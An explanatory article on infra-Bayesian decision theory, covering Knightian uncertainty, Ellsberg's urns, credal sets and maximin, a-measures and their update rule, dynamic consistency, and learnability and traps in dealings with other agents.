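# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and Knightian uncertainty about other agents

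## What is Knightian uncertainty about other agents?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making and learning for agents that cannot describe their surroundings with a single probability distribution. AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in 2020. A standard Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be and takes the action with the highest expected value. An infra-Bayesian agent can work with a set of probability distributions, without any view on which one is right, and it ranks each plan by its lowest expected value across the set.

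Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability distribution. Other agents cause much of it because they may be as complicated as the agent trying to predict them, and may be making predictions too. If an agent cannot assign probabilities to what others will do and so prepares for the worst, when is it best to leave them alone, and when is it best to interfere? Does the answer change under a different decision rule, or when we account for the limits on what a real agent can compute?

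### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, Knight distinguished risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) summarises risk in Knight's sense as uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent. Unmeasurable uncertainty, in Ellsberg's summary, arises when the decision-maker does not know the relevant frequencies, cannot calculate the odds from first principles, or faces an event that is in some sense unique.

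Many theorists doubted that Knight's second kind, unmeasurable uncertainty, mattered in practice. Frank Ramsey and, later, Leonard Savage proposed to infer people's probabilities from their bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if England bats first than if Australia does thinks England is more likely to bat first. If a person's bets satisfy certain axioms of consistency, that person acts exactly as if they had a probability for every event, even events with no statistics, and unmeasurable uncertainty reduces to risk. Ellsberg looked for choices in which sensible people violate the axioms and, after thinking it over, still stand by what they chose.

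His best-known case has two urns. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in an undisclosed proportion. Bet A pays $100 if a ball drawn from urn I is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D are the same bets on urn II. Subjects usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they value C below A.

No probability for a red ball from urn II fits these valuations, as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows. Let $q$ be that probability, and suppose the subject values money in proportion to its amount. Then C is worth $100q$ dollars and D is worth $100(1-q)$ dollars, so together they are worth 100 dollars. A and B together are also worth 100 dollars. But if C and D are each worth less than either A or B, then C and D together must be worth less than A and B together, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for every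 $q$, including those that make red and black unequally likely.

Ellsberg called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and held that it follows a definite rule, though one that uses no single set of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern is robust among experimental subjects but far from universal, and some later experiments found it to be rarer than economists had supposed. The same entry credits a rival explanation to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet probably has some advantage, and subjects may carry that suspicion into the laboratory. A model in which they hold ordinary probabilities but think someone may have rigged the odds yields the same choices, so Ellsberg's subjects may have been worrying about another agent.

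### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The alternative to a single prior is a credal set, which is a closed convex set $\kappa$ of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed means it contains its limit points. The expected value of a bet under an average of two distributions lies between its values under the two, so adding averages to a set never lowers the bet's minimum expected value. Adding limit points doesn't lower it either.

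The minimum is what counts. The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is the smallest expected value it has under any distribution in the set:

$$\underline{E}_\kappa[f] = \min_{\nu \in \kappa} E_\nu[f]$$

The maximin rule is to choose the action whose lower expectation is highest. With $r(a,b)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $b$,

$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a} \; \min_{\nu \in \kappa} \; E_{b \sim \nu}[r(a,b)]$$

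When a decision unfolds over time, $a$ stands for a policy, which specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Γ-maximin. If $\kappa$ has only one member, the rule reduces to maximising expected value.

Suppose an agent thinks the chance $q$ of drawing red from urn II is between 0.4 and 0.6. Buying bet C for $p$ dollars has an expected value of $100q - p$, which is lowest at $q = 0.4$, so the agent will pay up to $40. For bet D the worst case is $q = 0.6$, and the agent will again pay up to $40. For urn I the interval is the single point 0.5, so its bets are worth $50 each. Valuing the bets on urn I above those on urn II is the Ellsberg pattern. The two $40 valuations add up to less than $100 because each uses a different distribution. An agent that already owned both C and D would value the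 pair at $100, since one of them is bound to pay.

Ellsberg's subjects never got to choose a colour freely. He remarked in a footnote that if they could, they might toss a coin to decide, which could change their choices. It does change them under the maximin rule, because an agent that picks between C and D with a fair coin wins with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever the urn contains, and the $10 discount for uncertainty disappears. For a Bayesian, some deterministic choice is always at least as good as any randomised one, but Kosoy points out that with a credal set, randomising can be strictly better than every deterministic choice.

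The formula has the structure of a zero-sum game between the agent, who picks $a$, and an adversary, who picks $\nu$ from the set. The adversary is a mathematical device, so an agent can apply the rule to the weather without assuming that the weather is hostile. When the uncertainty is about other agents, however, this device is easy to confuse with a real adversary, and the difference matters a good deal to whether caution is sensible.

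### Why other agents are hard to put a probability on

Draws from an urn are hard to predict when nobody has counted the balls. Another agent is hard to predict for a further reason, which more data may not fix. A reasoner has to be able to work with each of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the reasoner itself. None of them can therefore fully describe an agent as powerful as the reasoner. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit irreflexivity.

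The problem gets worse if the other agent is also modelling the reasoner. Suppose that Omega, the powerful predictor in many thought experiments, has a perfect model of Bob. If Bob had a perfect model of Omega, he would also have a perfect model of himself. But as Kosoy observed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, someone who hears a prediction of their own behaviour can do the opposite. An opponent can defeat any fixed prior in the same way. On each round, the opponent computes whether the prior makes 0 or 1 more likely, then plays the other. The prior therefore never assigns more than a 50% probability to what actually happens, however long the game lasts.

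Gelb's introduction gives an example of how this can lose money. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of the answer yes, and chooses one to ask Bob. Bob may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has at least an even chance of being right on whichever question he hears, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But Omega knows both answers and how Bob would bet, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right on both, which has a probability of 1/4 if the answers are independent. His true expected gain is then 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

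A different prior would not help Bob if it still treats the answers and Omega's choice as unaffected by his bet. Whatever probability he gives to yes after hearing the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so he expects to profit from betting. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian of the story, holds the set of all joint distributions Bob might have held. For any plan of bets she makes, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks the question she gets wrong. Betting therefore has a negative lower expectation, while declining has a lower expectation of zero, so she declines.

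Ingrid declines only because the example gives her no coin. If she could choose each answer with a coin toss that Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set, and betting would be worth five cents, as it was with the urns. Kosoy and Appel's original work restricts agents to deterministic policies, partly because it is a strong assumption that an agent has a source of random bits the environment can never observe. The payoff Ingrid can guarantee herself therefore depends on how well the other agent can predict her.

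A reader commenting on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* offered a counterexample to the claim that an agent must be able to simulate a thing in order to learn about it. In the example, one of two hidden rules labels every network. The first rule gives the size of the network's largest clique (a group of nodes all linked to one another), and the second gives the size of its largest independent set (a group of nodes with no links between them). Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large networks, but an agent can distinguish the rules with one query. If it presents a network of $n$ nodes with every pair linked, the label is $n$ under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply in that discussion was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people could both write down and feasibly learn will contain an exact description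 of the real universe. This is convincing about the universe but less obviously right about a single opponent in a well-defined game, a narrower case that game theorists had already studied for decades.

### Realizability and the grain of truth

Most results about learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. For a prior over a countable list of hypotheses, this means that the prior gives the truth positive probability, which theorists call having a grain of truth. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then ensures that the agent's forecasts eventually match what happens, at least along the course of action it follows.

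Without realizability the guarantee no longer holds, though how badly the agent does varies. Gelb's introduction describes an agent that believes it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast available to it. If the run lengths instead double (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent ends each run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly and is wrong for longer each time. An opponent that changes its behaviour just when others have learnt its habits would look much like this.

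In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the question of whether a group of Bayesian players can all have a grain of truth about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states the question in general form, as two requirements on a class of strategies and a class of games. First, each player's beliefs must give a nonzero probability to everything that can actually happen, whichever game in the class they are playing and whichever strategies in the class the others follow. Second, the class of strategies must include at least one strategy that is best given those beliefs.

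Each requirement is easy to meet by itself. It is easy to spread a prior over a small class of strategies, but a player who reasons well about that class tends to end up with a strategy outside it. If the class is enlarged to include that strategy, the prior has to cover the additions, and the best strategy changes again. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so two AIXIs in one environment each lie outside the other's hypotheses. Limiting every agent's computing power recreates the same problem at that lower level of computing power. A Nash equilibrium meets both requirements if each player starts out certain of the others' strategies, but then nobody has anything to learn. Results by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, between 1997 and 2005, ruled out several more interesting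 solutions.

The problem can be solved under some assumptions. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that Bayesian agents can have a grain of truth even when their environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents, provided that all of them can consult a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When each player's beliefs depend on everyone else's, it picks one consistent solution. Wyeth and colleagues extended and corrected the earlier work. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players who use this class converge to approximate Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot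 determine how close it has come.

Kosoy's doubts about this approach predate infra-Bayesianism. She granted that reflective oracles prove the problem is solvable in principle, and she worried least about their uncomputability, since bounded versions might exist. She was more troubled that many different reflective oracles exist and the results need every player to use the same one. The players have then in effect agreed beforehand on which equilibrium to play in every possible game, which strangers have not done. She also suspected that reflective oracles would help with little except games, whereas a good theory should treat other agents as one case of an environment too complex to model. Her objection to requiring a shared oracle still applies to the 2025 result, which depends on the players' common knowledge of the oracle's solution.

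### Incomplete models and the origins of infra-Bayesianism

Her own proposal at that time was to let an agent's models be incomplete. An agent that cannot simulate an equally powerful agent might still notice some regularity in the other's behavior. In her smallest example, the world consists of two bits, and the model's only constraint is that they differ. It doesn't specify the probability that the first bit is 0. The distributions over two bits form a tetrahedron with one corner for each outcome, and this model is the edge that joins 01 to 10. In general, an incomplete model, or imprecise hypothesis, is a convex set of distributions, like a credal set.

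To choose between strategies she used Savage's rule of minimax regret, and she named the resulting agents Bayes-Savage agents. The regret of a strategy $s$ under a distribution $\mu$ is its shortfall from the best that someone who knew $\mu$ could have expected:

$$R(s,\mu) = \max_{t} E_\mu[u(t)] - E_\mu[u(s)]$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility and $t$ ranges over all its strategies. The agent picks the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set. Suppose it wins one unit for correctly guessing the first of the two bits. Either fixed guess has a worst-case regret of 1, while a coin toss has a regret of at most one half, so a Bayes-Savage agent tosses the coin.

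At this stage Kosoy rejected maximin, with good reason. If an agent faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and its only belief is the set of all possible rates, then in the worst case every machine pays the minimum. No policy can guarantee more than that, so maximin ranks all policies equally, even after one machine has paid out a lot.

Infra-Bayesianism nonetheless returned to maximin in a modified form. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, each of which is a convex set of distributions, and it assumes the worst only within each one. If every policy does equally badly under a hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

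Daniel Filan, interviewing Kosoy, asked why an agent shouldn't average over the set and be an ordinary Bayesian. Kosoy answered with the example of an infinite string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with nothing specified about the odd ones. Any average over the distributions that fit this hypothesis is a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If the odd bits come from a process the agent can't compute, an agent that can only form computable averages has given probability one to something false. An agent that keeps the whole set avoids this error and can still use what it knows about the even bits.

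Most of the ingredients of infra-Bayesianism are older. "Credal set" is Isaac Levi's term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits him with both the requirement that such sets be convex and the view that declining to name a number can be a clear-headed response to thin evidence, though his decision rule differed from the infra-Bayesian one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed lower expectations, which he called lower previsions, into a full theory of statistics. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which axioms on preference make a person choose exactly as if by maximin over a closed convex set of priors. Kosoy told AXRP that she had barely read this literature when the idea came to her, so she partly rediscovered it. She claimed as new the connection to reinforcement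 learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting, and some generalisation of the sets.

Convex sets of probability distributions suffice for an agent that fixes its whole policy at the start and never departs from it. But if an agent revises its beliefs as observations arrive, updating each distribution in the set separately can lead it to abandon a plan that it was right to make. Kosoy and Appel introduced a more general object, the a-measure, which pairs a scaled probability measure with a constant, to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier ones.

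## How does an infra-Bayesian agent choose and update?

### A plan that undoes itself

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Suppose someone draws a ball and pays an agent a prize of 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent learns only that it is red or black, and then bets on one of those colors for the same prize. Which bet should the agent plan to make?

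Let $t$ be the chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has a chance of 1/3, and yellow has the rest, $2/3 - t$. An agent that plans to bet on red will win if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability $1 - t$ and may be as low as 1/3. An agent that plans to bet on black will win if the ball is black or yellow. The urn holds exactly 60 such balls, so its chance of winning is 2/3 whatever $t$ is. The maximin rule therefore favours black, because its worst-case chance of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for red.

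Then the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and keep all the results. The chance of red becomes $\frac{1/3}{1/3+t}$, which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black becomes $\frac{t}{1/3+t}$, which lies between 0 and 2/3. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent switches to red, even though it had planned for this exact announcement. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have paid up to 1/3 beforehand to be bound to black.

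Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks highest at the start still ranks highest when it has to act. The agent at the urn fails this test because updating discards its reason for preferring black. The bet on black and the prize on yellow hedge each other, since an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. After the update, the worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, and the agent's distributions no longer include the 2/3 chance it had of winning on yellow in that urn.

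adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a guide to the theory, finds two faults in updating each distribution separately. Besides the inconsistency, the procedure discards how well each distribution predicted the observation. An urn with 60 black balls makes "not yellow" certain, while an urn with none gives it a chance of only 1/3. After separate updates the two stand side by side as if they had predicted equally well.

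The agent can easily repair the second fault by deleting the part of each distribution that the observation rules out, without scaling the remainder back up to a total of 1. But this doesn't restore consistency. In the urn example, it leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and $t$ on black, so red still guarantees 1/3 and black still guarantees 0. This repair alone can even make matters worse. If an observation had a probability of 50% under one distribution and 1% under another, the second shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so every policy scores very little under it and it tends to set the minimum. The distribution that predicted the observation worst then has the most influence on the agent's choice. Policies score so little under it because nearly all their value lay in branches where the agent would have seen something else, and the deletion removed those branches.

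### A-measures and infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to keep a record of that value. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda \ge 0$ is a scale factor and $b \ge 0$ is a constant. If the agent's payoff is $f$, which they take to lie between 0 and 1, the a-measure gives it the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

The scale $\lambda$ is the weight that $\mu$ has left after past observations, and $b$ is the value of the branches those observations ruled out.

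An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \left(\lambda E_\mu[f] + b\right)$$

The agent chooses the policy for which this number is highest. The set must be closed and convex, like a credal set. It must also be normalised, meaning that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. The full definition adds every point that could never lower the minimum, including some with negative weights, so two sets that always yield the same lower expectations become the same set. The proofs use these extra points, but they never affect which policy the agent chooses.

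A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0. Other infradistributions can express more graded attitudes. Suppose an agent has 50 cents and may bet any part of it on heads at even odds. With a credal set, its worst-case expected wealth is linear in the stake, so it bets everything or nothing. Suppose instead that its infradistribution is generated by two a-measures, both with $b = 0$. One assigns probability 1 to heads and has $\lambda = 1$, and the other assigns probability 1 to tails and has $\lambda = 3$. A stake of $x$ dollars has the value $0.5 + x$ under the first and $3(0.5 - x)$ under the second. The smaller of the two is greatest at $x = 0.25$, where both equal 0.75, so the agent bets half its money.

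Such a set is harder to interpret than a credal set. With a credal set, the maximin score is a minimum for the agent's expected payoff if the true distribution is in the set, and there is no guarantee otherwise. With unequal scales, the minimum depends on the true distribution. In the coin example, a score of 0.75 guarantees 75 cents if the coin lands heads and 25 cents if it lands tails.

Infradistributions can also be described by the expected values they assign to payoffs, which explains why so much of probability theory carries over to them. Under a single distribution, the expected value of an even mixture of two bets is the average of their expected values. Under an infradistribution it is at least the average and may be more, because one bet can do well where the other does badly. That is, the expectation is concave instead of linear. This is why Ellsberg's bets on the two-colour urn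 were worth $40 each and $100 as a pair. Kosoy and Appel also proved the converse, that any concave way of valuing payoffs comes from exactly one infradistribution, provided that the valuation is normalised, varies continuously in a suitable sense and never gives a lower value to a payoff that is at least as good in every outcome.

### The update rule

At the start, each distribution over the three colours is an a-measure with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it deletes the weight on yellow and adds that weight's contribution to the expected payoff to $b$. Yellow pays 1, so this adds $2/3 - t$. The table gives the result for the two extreme urns, which are the only ones needed to find the minimum.

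| | No black balls | 60 black balls | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Weight on black | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Constant $b$ | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Value of betting on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of betting on black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Black wins by 2/3 to 1/3, exactly as it did beforehand, and the agent carries out its plan.

The general rule needs two more symbols. Let $L$ equal 1 in the histories that fit the observation and 0 in all others, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent would have received in the others. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind, which applies the following step to every a-measure in its set:

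$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \left(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\right)$$

The new set will usually break the normalisation condition. To restore it, the agent subtracts from every $b$ the amount that it was sure to have from the other branches, then divides everything by a common factor $P$. The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ after the observation is then

$$\underline{E}_{\Psi \mid L,g}[f] = \frac{\underline{E}_\Psi[Lf + (1-L)g] - \underline{E}_\Psi[(1-L)g]}{P}$$

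$$P = \underline{E}_\Psi[L + (1-L)g] - \underline{E}_\Psi[(1-L)g]$$

Dynamic consistency follows from this formula. The first term in the numerator is the score that the agent gave, before the observation, to the complete plan of getting $f$ if $L$ happens and $g$ if it does not. The other terms don't depend on $f$, so each option's later score is its earlier score minus a constant, divided by a positive constant, and the ranking stays the same. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a later part of the original series on the theory, has a corresponding theorem for complete policies. If what the agent would do in every other history is held fixed, it prefers one continuation to another after the observation exactly when it preferred the corresponding policy at the start, and ties remain ties.

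The factor $P$ takes the place of the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule, but in general it isn't a probability. In the urn example $P$ equals 1, even though the agent was far from sure that the ball would not be yellow. $P$ measures how much the agent's guaranteed score could still vary with what happens after the observation. If $P$ is 0, nothing that happens later can affect that score, and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero.

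When the set contains a single distribution $\mu$, its expectation is linear and splits into a part for $L$ and a part for everything else. The part that contains $g$ cancels, $P$ becomes the ordinary probability $\mu(L)$, and the formula becomes $E_\mu[Lf]/\mu(L)$, which is Bayes' rule. The same holds for a set built by averaging single distributions with fixed weights. Aryal and colleagues used this result, which follows from the mathematics alone, to test their program. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent the same beliefs about a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. With matched random seeds, the two agents' choices and results were identical in all four versions of the task, which is evidence that the code is correct.

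### What consistency costs

A Bayesian agent can forget $g$ because it cancels in Bayes' rule, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to keep it. In the urn example, suppose yellow pays $c$ instead of 1, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3, because its worst case is an urn with no yellow balls. The plan to bet on black guarantees $2c/3$, because its worst case is an urn with no black balls. Black is therefore the better plan if $c$ is above 1/2, and red is better if $c$ is below 1/2. So even after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, its best bet depends on how much yellow would have paid.

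Economists use the word consequentialism for the opposite requirement, that once an observation rules out some outcomes, their payoffs should no longer count. This is distinct from the ethical doctrine of the same name. For an agent with a single prior, the requirement does not conflict with dynamic consistency. *Inertial Updating* (2023) shows that an expected-utility maximiser who satisfies both, along with a further coherence condition, must follow Bayes' rule after every event of nonzero probability. This result is in line with earlier work by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton and by Paolo Ghirardato.

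With the credal set for the urn, no rule can both ignore $c$ and always keep to the best plan. A rule that ignores $c$ recommends the same bet for every $c$, but the best plan changes at $c = 1/2$, so the rule must overturn the plan on one side or the other. Updating every distribution separately leads the agent to bet on red, which overturns the plan whenever $c$ is above 1/2. Some theorists prefer to keep only the distributions that made the observation most likely. This maximum-likelihood rule retains just the urn with 60 black balls and leads the agent to bet on black, which overturns the plan whenever $c$ is below 1/2.

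*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) gives axioms for a family of rules that includes both of these rules as extremes. The agent keeps the distributions that are plausible enough given the observation and applies Bayes' rule to those. The paper accepts that such an agent will sometimes reverse its plans, but argues that it may have good reason to, since the observation is evidence about which distribution is right. This argument is somewhat convincing in the urn example. "Not yellow" favours urns with many black balls, so someone who had planned on red might reasonably switch to black on hearing it. The argument is less convincing for the switch from black to red that opened this section, because there the agent kept every distribution and inferred nothing about which was more likely. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes as a compromise a weaker form of dynamic consistency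 that models with several priors can satisfy.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps full dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, so beliefs can no longer be separated from values. Two agents who start with the same credal set and see the same evidence may end up with different infradistributions if they had different amounts at stake on yellow. A Bayesian could pass her updated probabilities to a colleague with entirely different goals, but an infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs are useful only to an agent with the same payoffs in the branches that did not happen.

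Those payoffs also depend on what the agent would have done. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (as Diffractor) and Kosoy (as Vanessa), gives an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

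Suppose the coin lands heads. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so an agent that considers only these rewards and probabilities is indifferent. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts $b$, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS if the agent would have said "tails" on seeing tails. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent should say "tails".

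Now suppose the agent would have said "heads" on seeing tails, which is a poor policy. Then $b$ falls to 0 in COPY but stays at 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the right answer has changed even though the agent has made the same observation.

The update defined in *belief functions and decision theory* requires a complete account of what the agent would do in every history other than the one it is in, and the paper presents this as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet. As adamShimi observes, a consistent update lets an agent work out its decisions as they arise and still act as the ideal initial plan would have required, but the theory does not explain how to compute the value of the branches that did not happen. This is harder when those branches contain other agents, because to fill in $b$ the agent needs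 to know how they would have responded, under each distribution in its set, to things it never did.

### A prior over imprecise hypotheses

At the urn the agent had one imprecise hypothesis. Usually it will have several, and it can combine them in two ways. A classical mixture gives the hypotheses $\Psi_1, \Psi_2, \dots$ prior weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. To form it, take one a-measure from each hypothesis, average them using the weights, and collect all the averages that can arise in this way. A Knightian mixture is the union of the hypotheses and carries no weights. (Filling in the union to make it convex doesn't alter any lower expectation.) The two mixtures assign a payoff $f$ the values

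$$\text{classical: } \sum_i w_i\, \underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[f] \qquad\qquad \text{Knightian: } \min_i\, \underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[f]$$

The classical formula is a weighted sum because the a-measure within each hypothesis is chosen independently of the others, so the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minimums.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to lend money to a stranger. Keeping the money is worth 0.5. Lending it is worth 1 if the stranger repays and 0 otherwise. Under one hypothesis the chance of repayment is between 0.6 and 0.8, and under the other it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the hypotheses have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, lending scores $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.54$, so the agent lends. With a Knightian mixture of the two, lending scores 0, so the agent keeps its money.

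Infra-Bayesianism uses a classical mixture as its prior. This answers a common objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that one might have a stroke in the next few seconds and nobody should plan around that. An infra-Bayesian agent can include a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke and leaves much else open. Under that hypothesis, the worst case is not sudden death, so the agent's plans for next year affect its score. A hypothesis under which the stroke is certain doesn't affect the choice, because every plan scores the same under it.

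It may seem odd for an agent to assign precise probabilities to whole theories of a stranger when it can't assign them to the stranger's actions. One suggestion is to start with an ordinary prior that favours simple hypotheses. Most of the hypotheses it covers are too complex for the agent to compute with, so the agent replaces each of these with a cruder one that it can compute with and that still contains the original. The cruder hypothesis gets the original's weight, and Knightian uncertainty covers the lost detail. The weights can also be imprecise, so an agent with no grounds for any particular prior can use a set of priors.

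Weights change with evidence in much the same way as a Bayesian's do. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating a classical mixture gives the same result as updating each hypothesis separately and then reweighting them:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i P_i}{\sum_j w_j P_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is the factor $P$ from the update rule, calculated for hypothesis $i$. For a precise hypothesis, $P_i$ is the probability of the observation, and the update is Bayes' theorem. For an imprecise one, it also depends on what the agent would have received had the observation been different. In the three-colour urn, hearing "not yellow" gives a factor of 1 if yellow would have paid 1, but 1/3 if yellow would have paid nothing. If a hypothesis implies that the agent's choices no longer affect the payoff it is guaranteed after the observation, that hypothesis gets a factor of 0 and drops out of the prior. The agent can then concentrate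 on the hypotheses under which its actions still make a difference, as long as there is at least one.

### Learning and traps

A Bayesian learns when her beliefs approach the truth. An agent that has only imprecise hypotheses can't do that, because none of them describes the truth completely, so Kosoy and Appel define learning by results instead. A hypothesis about an environment, which they write $\Theta$, assigns to every policy $\pi$ a set of a-measures over the histories that might follow from it. The agent earns a reward $r_n$ between 0 and 1 at each step $n$, and its utility is the discounted average $U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_n \gamma^n r_n$. The closer the discount factor $\gamma$ is to 1, the more patient the agent. The regret of $\pi$ under the hypothesis is

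$$R(\pi, \Theta, U_\gamma) = \max_{\pi^*} \underline{E}_{\Theta(\pi^*)}[U_\gamma] - \underline{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U_\gamma]$$

The benchmark is therefore the best guarantee available to someone who knew from the start that $\Theta$ was true. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose one policy for each $\gamma$ so that this regret shrinks to zero under every hypothesis in the collection as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the true environment fits several of the hypotheses, a patient agent that has learnt the collection will do at least about as well as the best of their guarantees.

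Suppose an agent can bet on each bit of a sequence in which a fair coin determines the even-numbered bits and another agent chooses the odd-numbered ones. Under one hypothesis, nothing is known about the odd-numbered bits. Under a second, the other agent chooses 1 somewhat more often than 0. A sensible policy is to bet on 1 at an odd-numbered position now and then, to bet more if this goes well, and to stop if the bets keep losing. The trial bets risk only a small loss under the first hypothesis and lead to a steady profit under the second. The agent can follow this policy without knowing how the other agent makes its choices.

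An infra-Bayesian agent with only one imprecise hypothesis may have nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues built a two-armed bandit in which the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities before every pull. Their agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would do so even if the first arm had paid better for a thousand rounds. They defend this as correct because whatever controls the first arm might be luring the agent in. That is reasonable if the agent knows only the ranges of probabilities. If it also gave some weight to the hypothesis that the payout rates are fixed, a long winning run on the first arm would be a reason to pull it more.

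Some collections of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose that an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back through the one it chooses. Behind one door it will earn 1 at every step, and behind the other it will earn 0. Under hypothesis A the good door is on the left, and under hypothesis B it is on the right. If the agent goes left, its regret under B is 1, and if it goes right, its regret under A is 1. Raising $\gamma$ toward 1 doesn't reduce this regret, because the agent gets no evidence until after it has made an irreversible choice. If the agent could come back, it could try the left door and leave if it earned nothing. It would lose only one or two steps of reward, which have almost no effect on its regret when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

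The bad door is a trap, and traps hinder Bayesian agents just as much. They come up naturally in dealings with others. If a neighbour will never forgive a first offence, an agent can't safely experiment to find out what offends them.

When a collection is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a special strategy for exploring it. According to a proposition in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, any policy that is optimal for a prior that gives some weight to every hypothesis in the collection will learn the collection as the agent becomes more patient. When there are traps, there is no such result, and the agent's choice depends on its prior. For example, an agent that gives A a weight of 0.7 goes left, despite the 0.3 weight on ruin.

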